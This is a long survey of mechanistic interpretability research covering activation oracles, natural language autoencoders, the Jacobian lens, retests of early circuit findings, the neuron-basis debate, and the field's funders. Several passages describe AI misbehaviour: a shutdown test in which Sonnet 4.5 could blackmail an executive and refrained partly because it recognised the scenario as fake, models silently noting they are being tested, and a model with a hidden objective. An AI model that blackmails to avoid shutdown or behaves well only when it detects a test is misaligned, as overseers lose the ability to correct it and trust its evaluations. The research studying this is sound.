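Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explained that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complex outputs that people still have to interpret. Language models can instead learn to describe activations in ordinary prose. Adam Karvonen and colleagues used the term "activation oracles" for models that answer questions about an activation, such as whether it came from French text. Researchers train these models on questions whose answers they already know.

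An oracle's answer can combine a cue from the question with made-up details. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated, made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

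A natural language autoencoder gets no question. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both first practise on summaries written by Claude, then train together to lower the error. The usual score is

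1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations),

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

On the carrot couplet, the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description, then used the second model to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to Opus's own changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This is some evidence that the description captured a plan Opus was using.

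The method proved useful in audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. This led researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts also mentioned that Opus was being tested. In seven of those ten, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test.

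Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's auditing game. AI agents using a natural language autoencoder could find the source of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents. However, the natural language autoencoder had an advantage in this comparison because it began as a copy of the model being audited and so already had that model's knowledge.

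The descriptions also contain many false details. One said that a text about Korean history cited a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) points out that training rewards an accurate reconstruction and does not require the description to be readable or true. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens, but researchers could check this only for claims about the input text. They have no visible fact against which to check a claim that Opus suspects it is being tested, and the model writing the description might have inferred the claim without finding it in the activation. The descriptions also do not show which part of an activation led to a claim or what algorithm the model used.

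### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a much cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same directions. Suppose later layers usually turn the vector (1, 0) into (0, 1), which the model's output matrix U reads as "spider". The logit lens would miss "spider" in the earlier vector. The new lens first applies a matrix Jₖ that makes the usual conversion. Leaving aside some rescaling,

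scores after layer k = U Jₖ hₖ.

To find Jₖ, the researchers measured how a tiny change in hₖ would alter the model's final vectors at the same and later positions. They averaged the results over positions and a thousand prompts. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model more likely to output, now or later.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

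Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the name J-space for combinations of a small number of these word directions. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations but has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part. Removing the most active J-space directions left fluency and simple recall largely intact but reduced success at multi-step reasoning almost to zero.

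The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that specialised brain processes share information through a small common channel. The experiments support a limited comparison with this theory, because one swap can affect several kinds of answer. For example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that Sonnet gave. In a wider test of 192 such swaps, only 76 produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. The paper takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. Anthropic invited commentaries from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) and from Nanda, whose commentary included an independent replication of some findings on an open model.

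A word in the lens's readout may play no part in the task. When Sonnet continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout, but swapping it for "French" left the continuation in Spanish. When the researchers instead asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the same swap changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Researchers therefore need to check the lens by intervention, as they do with a probe.

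The lens also lists only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and it does not show how the listed concepts relate. The researchers cannot make sense of some readouts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic had requested, accepted the main claims and expected the lens to be useful, for example in suggesting explanations for odd behaviour during audits, but limited.

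One such audit used a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as Sonnet read the scenario, and Sonnet never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed directions for such concepts, it sometimes did. This suggests that Sonnet's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, but the lens does not identify the circuit connecting that recognition to the behaviour.

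## Early findings and founding claims tested again, 2021 to 2026

Anyone can download GPT-2 small, so researchers who doubted a published circuit could rerun the experiments. Many did, and others retested the three claims of *Zoom In*. Most of the mechanisms in the early papers did exist, but the broader conclusions people had drawn from them were less well supported.

### The name circuit

Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of GPT-2's preference for "Mary" over "John". In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that such scores depend heavily on seemingly minor choices in the experiment. An experimenter can replace a head's whole output or only what it passes along certain connections, and can take the replacement from one other prompt or from an average over many.

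Suppose, for example, that a head outside the circuit signals only that the text contains people's names, and the name movers depend on that signal. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, so the signal would survive and the circuit would seem to work without that head. Averages over ordinary web pages would remove the signal, and the same circuit would fail. The 87% therefore measures how well the heads pick the right name when the model still has the information those sentences share.

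Other researchers studied why the model has backup heads. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, might lead a model to develop them, but it isn't required for similar compensation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, and later layers partly compensated for the removal.

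*Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, explained one of the negative heads. If earlier layers predict a word that occurs in the text, this head finds the word and lowers its score. This behavior accounted for 77% of the head's effect across ordinary text. It also explains some of the apparent backup. When experimenters remove the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative head has less to suppress and the score partly recovers. On the name task, this produced 39% of the recovery.

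Later studies supported the role of the heads but raised doubts about the algorithm that Wang and colleagues inferred from them. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found the circuit again in GPT-2 medium in 2023, and it shared about 78% of its heads with the circuit for a question about the colours of objects. The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and gives the other one, so it offers no way to choose when both names appear twice. Jatin Nainani and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 small still did well on such sentences, using the same heads with some extra connections.

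### Induction heads in larger models

The explanation of how an induction head works has held up, but the claim that these heads perform most in-context learning in models of any size has not, at least in its original form. Eric Todd and colleagues identified rival candidates in 2023, when they showed that some heads carry a summary of the task. When a model reads "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", these heads output what Todd and colleagues called a function vector, which in this case amounts to "give the opposite". If an experimenter adds that vector while the model reads "tall:" with no examples, the model tends to answer "short".

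In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Some heads are both, so Yin and Steinhardt also tried removing only induction heads that scored low as function vector heads. This barely reduced accuracy on tasks with a few examples in the prompt. Removing function vector heads reduced it much more, especially in the larger models.

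Olsson and colleagues had instead measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens, and induction heads matter more for that. In 2024, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova found that removing a small share of the induction heads from Llama 3 8B lowered its performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, though some of those heads may also have been function vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. They suggested that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, the sudden improvement that Olsson and colleagues saw early in training could depend on induction heads even though the finished model relies mainly on function vector heads.

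### Where a model stores a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find the layers where GPT-2 XL stores facts, and then to change a fact there. Their search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
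3. Repeat the noisy run, restoring one saved activation at a time, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across more than a thousand facts, restoring activations at the last token of the subject helped most in the middle layers, peaking around layer 15 of 48. Most of that effect passed through the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve stored information about the subject.

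Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix W in such a layer. Let k be the matrix's input at the last token of "Space Needle", and let v be an output that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Paris". ROME replaces W with

W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C records which inputs are common, so that the edit disturbs ordinary ones as little as possible. Ignoring C, suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), k is (1, 0) and v is (5, 1). The new rows are (5, 1) and (1, 3), with these effects:

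| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Space Needle | (2, 0) | (5, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a partly similar subject | (2, 2.4) | (3.8, 3) |

The edited model placed the Space Needle in Paris even when the question was reworded. Many people took this as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model stored the fact.

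In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact to particular layers of a model shows where to edit it. They traced facts in GPT-J, edited the same facts at various layers, and found that edits worked no better where tracing had found a stronger effect. Some layers were better to edit than others, but they were much the same layers for every fact. The researchers also tried other editing goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing results were related to editing success in one version of the task, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

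An edit can succeed in a layer that never held the fact, because whatever that layer adds to the residual stream reaches all later layers. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact is stored. The tracing result may still be right about where information about the subject passes.

Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that editing methods often failed to update facts that follow from the edited one, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Later work also makes it less likely that a fact is stored in a single place. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

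### A second way to add on a circle

Nanda and colleagues had explained how a network performs modular addition so thoroughly that their work became an example of what the field could achieve. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues trained similar networks and found that some use a different algorithm.

These networks also place each number on a circle, but they average the two points where Nanda's network multiplies. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that points halfway between the two angles. Doubling the line's angle gives the sum. On the 12-hour clock used earlier, three sums that all equal 2 work out as follows:

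| Sum | Angles | Angle of the average | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° and 30° | 30° | 60°, the position of 2 |
| 9 + 5 | 270° and 150° | 210° | 420°, or 60° again |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | none, since the average is at the centre | nothing to double |

The first two averages lie on the same line but on opposite sides of the centre, so later neurons only need to detect the line. Zhong and colleagues called the method "Pizza" because it cuts the disc into slices. Opposite numbers such as 10 and 4 cancel out. A network using Pizza therefore does badly on nearly opposite pairs and needs several circles with different step sizes to compensate. The researchers used this weakness to tell the two algorithms apart by their errors.

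Changing the network's width or how freely its attention could vary was enough to switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran both in parallel. The explanation of Nanda's original network still stands, but numbers arranged in a circle do not always mean that a network uses the same algorithm. Whether the two methods count as different algorithms also depends on how much detail is considered part of an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of a single, more general one.

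### Are features directions?

One of the better tests of the first claim in *Zoom In*, that features correspond to directions, used the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board. Linear probes could not reliably distinguish squares with black pieces from squares with white ones, but more flexible probes could, so this feature did not seem to be a direction. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg reported that linear probes worked very well if the labels were "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding those directions to the activations also changed which moves the model predicted as legal.

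*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) challenged the claim that every feature has only one dimension. Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one. They grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and looked at the shape each group formed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months.

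Engels and colleagues counted a circle as a single two-dimensional feature, because each point needs two numbers that can't vary independently, as their squares must add up to a constant. They asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. When they moved its activation to a different point on the circle, the answer changed to match, so the model was using the circle.

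Olah argued in July 2024 that such features fit the original idea if "linear" means that a network combines features by adding them and represents a stronger feature with a longer vector. On that reading, a circular feature occupies a plane instead of a line, and the rest of the theory need not change. Sparse autoencoders, however, would have to divide the circle among several one-dimensional entries.

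In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a clearer exception in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. Some of the networks stored each token at a different scale, so the vector's size mattered as well as its direction. Nobody has shown that large language models depend on such codes.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied universality with tasks like modular addition, in which a network combines two operations, such as two ways of reordering five objects. Mathematicians have a complete list of ways to represent such operations as matrices, so the researchers knew in advance which features a network might learn. They found that every network used features from this list and combined them by the same method, but which features it learned, and in what order, depended on the random starting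 weights.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects. They concluded that the networks sort the reorderings into blocks that behave alike. Another team had explained closely related networks differently, so even the shared method came into question.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons across five language models that differed only in their random starting weights. They calculated how strongly every neuron in one model correlated with every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts. These neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as a particular letter at the start of a word, or a recognisable function, such as making the model less certain of its next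 token.

The results fit a weak form of universality, in which networks use solutions from a common set but do not learn the same components. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest something similar, although they compared sparse autoencoders trained on a single language model, not on different ones.

### Superposition and the neurons of InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata withdrew the evidence for superposition that he had helped to present in *Zoom In* and argued that most neurons are readable without a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, so his employer has an interest in the claim. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman,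 OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in this work.

The essay re-examined the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), Cammarata looked again at the neuron's images and connections and found that it responds to sharp shapes that spread outwards in a V, including fox faces and rising flames, and that round shapes suppress it. He blamed the earlier interpretation partly on feature visualization, which had added misleading textures to the pictures.

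The second case was the car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons. If InceptionV1 had stored the car feature in those neurons, some later neuron should recover it, but Cammarata reports that none does. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata now thinks the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which may be dogs or cars. This seriously weakens the example, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature among unrelated neurons and later recovers it.

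This is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because neurons can be polysemantic without it. Suppose two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already warned against equating the two. By the same reasoning, making neurons easier to interpret does not prove that superposition has gone.

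Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He later trained a network of similar size on the same data, but with newer design features, including connections that let signals skip layers. They could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer. He also trained versions of this network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

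In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network. DeepTech深科技 reports that the layer's neurons came to represent broader shapes, such as any continuous curve or closed ring. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing in unrelated features, each neuron should have represented a mix of them instead. The test is less decisive than it seems because Elhage's toy networks were trained to restore every feature separately, whereas a network that classifies photographs may only need to detect "some kind of curve" without distinguishing ten orientations.

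Other studies of image networks found limits to using single neurons as the unit of explanation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors at orientations that no single neuron covered, and to split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did in AlexNet, an older network.

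### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata relied on AI agents that examine a neuron's activations, trace its connections and run experiments. Neurons in recent models have two ends, which he calls poles. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums, g and u, from the residual stream and outputs

a = SiLU(g) × u,

where SiLU is a function close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. If g is 3, SiLU gives 2.86, so the neuron outputs 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the output is only about 0.3 in size either way. The neuron adds a times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so its positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions.

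In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. OpenAI's 2023 project had found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results can't be compared directly to measure progress, because they come from different models, tools and standards.

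The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the answer changes with how many weak activations a researcher includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Counting by pole is also lenient, because a neuron that responds to one subject at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would pass twice. If the two poles of each neuron were independent, a 90% pass rate for poles would mean that both passed in only about 81% of neurons.

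Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to those it already detects as training proceeds. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". But a person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after seeing them, so the idea needs to be tested with predictions made in advance.

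His team had one agent write an explanation of a neuron and a second agent, with no access to the neuron, write texts that should or should not activate it if the explanation was right. In a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, among the explanations the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts meant not to. This is far better evidence than a plausible label, though an explanation can pass and still miss some of what the neuron does.

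### Goodfire's paper and work by others

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the fuller technical account, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

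Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons had caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest. Descriptions written by agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. That test was fairly easy because it used random text for comparison, and even a description that is much too broad can separate passages about cities from random ones. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

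In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. On questions like the one about Dallas and Austin, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answers by steering those neurons. The method does not require training a transcoder. Neurons in a small circuit can still have other functions elsewhere, so the result is stronger evidence that neurons are useful for tracing circuits than that each neuron has a single meaning.

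Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so it appears polysemantic when judged by its inputs but not by its output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that in practical tests, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

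### Objections to "already clean"

Goodfire had measured sparsity in one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
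|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if each of those neurons had a perfect label, an explanation of one token in the largest Gemma model would have 286,000 parts. The 92.2% figure also left out an expert that is active on every token. Once inneratom-ai counted it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of about 8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. It is still unknown whether this happens in the model Goodfire studied.

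Another objection concerns the texts used to test explanations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, pointed out that researchers want interpretability mainly for situations that nobody anticipated, so finding explanations that hold on ordinary documents may be the easy part. The post proposed testing explanations on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. It also suggested that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

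Established researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, mentions one researcher who called the essay the year's most important AI paper. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also objected that Cammarata had stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

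Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offered a way to reconcile much of the evidence. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greater, but not among MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while the 2022 toy models still describe the residual stream, where researchers have applied many of their sparse autoencoders. No outside group has checked the 90% figure yet, but inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

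## Universities, companies and funders, 2023 to 2026

The field had grown by the time researchers retested these results in 2026, but nobody has a good count of how much. In an April 2024 note for job seekers, published by Anthropic, Olah and four colleagues estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability. Their own team had 17 of them and had hired ten people during 2023. They did not explain how they arrived at 50, and they could easily have missed university researchers who did similar work under another name.

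Later estimates cover only parts of the field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) for work that applies light tools, such as probes and steering, to particular safety problems. Its estimate for sparse autoencoders and related methods was 50 to 100. The total would be 80 to 160 if nobody's time counted towards both, and 50 to 100 if the two groups overlapped as much as possible. These figures are also guesses, and the names listed under pragmatic interpretability include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom does this work full time. The field probably grew after April 2024, but the figures fit anything from almost no growth to a tripling.

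### Workshops and joint papers

In July 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Its organisers included Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, who came from academic research on language models, and Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan, who had published much of their early work on forums. A year earlier, people from both groups had been complaining about each other on social media. A regional meeting, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, began at Northeastern University in Boston that August and returned in 2025. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on the subject in December 2025. Workshops accept short and unfinished papers, so people who would otherwise only have posted a result on LessWrong could now get it reviewed too.

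Universities began teaching the subject too. Atkinson and Feucht wrote their notes on OpenAI's neuron explanations for a course at Northeastern, where the computer scientist David Bau leads a large interpretability group.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long paper led by Lee Sharkey, had 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several of the nonprofits described below, and universities including Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv. The paper divides the field's unsolved problems into those of method, those of application, and those that concern society and policy.

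The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues had 27 authors, among them Geva and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman, who had both worked on the earlier paper. Most are at universities, and six list Martian, an AI company. Only one lists a leading AI developer, Anthropic, alongside a post at MIT. The survey cites both conference papers and laboratory blog posts, and its overview diagram uses different colours for formally published work and work without peer review. Researchers had not agreed on what the field should achieve, and the survey divides it into six orientations with different goals, including complete reverse engineering, the study of how models learn, and models that interpret themselves.

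### Experiments on a borrowed model

In the same update as its note on jobs, Anthropic recommended a study by Samuel Marks, Can Rager and others, who had traced circuits of sparse autoencoder features in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Most academics could not afford to work with much larger open models. The 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, slightly more than ten graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold.

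The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau leads, keeps large open models running so that researchers can share them. The US National Science Foundation granted it $9 million in 2024. To patch an activation, a researcher does the following:

1. On a laptop, the researcher writes the experiment with a free software library called NNsight. The code might take the activation at layer 60 from "The Louvre is in", paste it into the same layer of "The Colosseum is in" and save the final scores.
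2. NNsight records these instructions without running the model and sends them to NDIF.
3. A server there runs the model on both prompts and makes the replacement at layer 60.
4. The server returns only the values that the researcher chose to save.

The experiment does not change the model's weights, so many people can use the same loaded copy. The companies' usual paid services don't allow the third step because they return text, sometimes with a few token probabilities, but give no access to activations.

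Researchers can use NDIF to patch and probe models from a laptop, but training a large sparse autoencoder still requires computing power close to the model. In Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream at one token has 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes, which is easy to send over the internet. A billion such vectors would take up about 33 terabytes, and researchers have trained large sparse autoencoders on many billions. They also cannot use NDIF to study models whose owners keep the weights private.

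### Nonprofits and the people who pay for them

Small nonprofits provide some of the field's shared tools. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, has received support from funders including Anthropic, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new groups.

Timaeus studies how a network's structure forms during training. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, and in particular the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. For example, if an imaginary network with two weights has a loss of w₁², w₂ can take any value without making the loss worse. A second imaginary network has a loss of w₁² + w₂², which constrains both weights. If the permitted loss becomes 100 times smaller, the range of acceptable weights shrinks tenfold in the first network and a hundredfold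 in the second, so their coefficients are ½ and 1. When the coefficient changes during training, the network may be developing a new mechanism, though researchers still have to find out what the mechanism does. Timaeus received its first grants through Manifund, a website where donors let chosen experts allocate some of the donors' money.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with early support from Open Philanthropy, initially worked on both interpretability and tests of model behaviour. Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey developed the first version of parameter decomposition there, then moved to Goodfire, where they published the second. Apollo now mainly studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a US charity founded in 2024, studies how AI models behave and builds free tools for this. Its researchers also found sparse circuits made of ordinary neurons.

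Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the most important charitable funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave Redwood Research millions of dollars when Redwood was studying circuits in GPT-2. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas, several of them involving interpretability.

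The field depends more on one donor than the number of funds suggests. Open Philanthropy has also been a major donor to the Long-Term Future Fund and to MATS. A newcomer could therefore train at MATS, live on a small grant and then join a nonprofit, with much of the money coming from the same two people at each stage. If they lost interest in the subject, the training, grants and nonprofits could all shrink at once. A few grantmakers also have an outsized influence on what people study, although they funded interpretability when hardly anyone else would.

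Governments are an alternative source of funding, but have given much less money to interpretability specifically. The clearest example of government support is the National Science Foundation's grant for NDIF. Britain's AI Security Institute hired interpretability researchers and in July 2025 helped to launch the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that also covers many other kinds of safety research. The same month, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended an interpretability programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, though the programme would need a budget before it could pay for any research.

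### Goodfire and its investors

Goodfire raised far more than any of the nonprofits by promising customers that interpretability would help them build better models. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described a start-up whose tools would help developers debug generative models. It raised two much larger rounds over the next 18 months:

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Anthropic's connection |
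|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | co-leads a fund that invested |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | invested directly |
| February 2026 | $150 million, valuing Goodfire at $1.25 billion | B Capital | not among the investors named |

The fund in the first row is the Anthology Fund, and Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes Goodfire as one of the fund's first investments. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei explained Anthropic's direct investment by calling mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for turning neural networks into systems people can understand and steer.

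Goodfire's first platform, Ember, gave customers access to the features inside a model. By 2026 the company offered what it called a "model design environment" for monitoring models in use and changing how they learn. It also worked with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute on models trained on biological data. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved a language model's made-up statements and, by examining another company's model, found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. The company listed these successes while announcing an investment, so they are better evidence of what it is selling than of how well the methods work in general.

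The same announcement describes a team from "frontier labs and top research universities" whose members had put academic careers on hold. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at Google DeepMind. Anthropic also recruited from universities. Before joining the company, Wes Gurnee had compared neurons across language models at MIT, and Samuel Marks had worked with Bau at Northeastern. Researchers who move to companies gain access to private models and much more computing power, but universities lose people who could have trained students and checked the companies' claims from outside. Nobody has counted how many have left, so it is hard to tell whether new students are replacing them fast enough.

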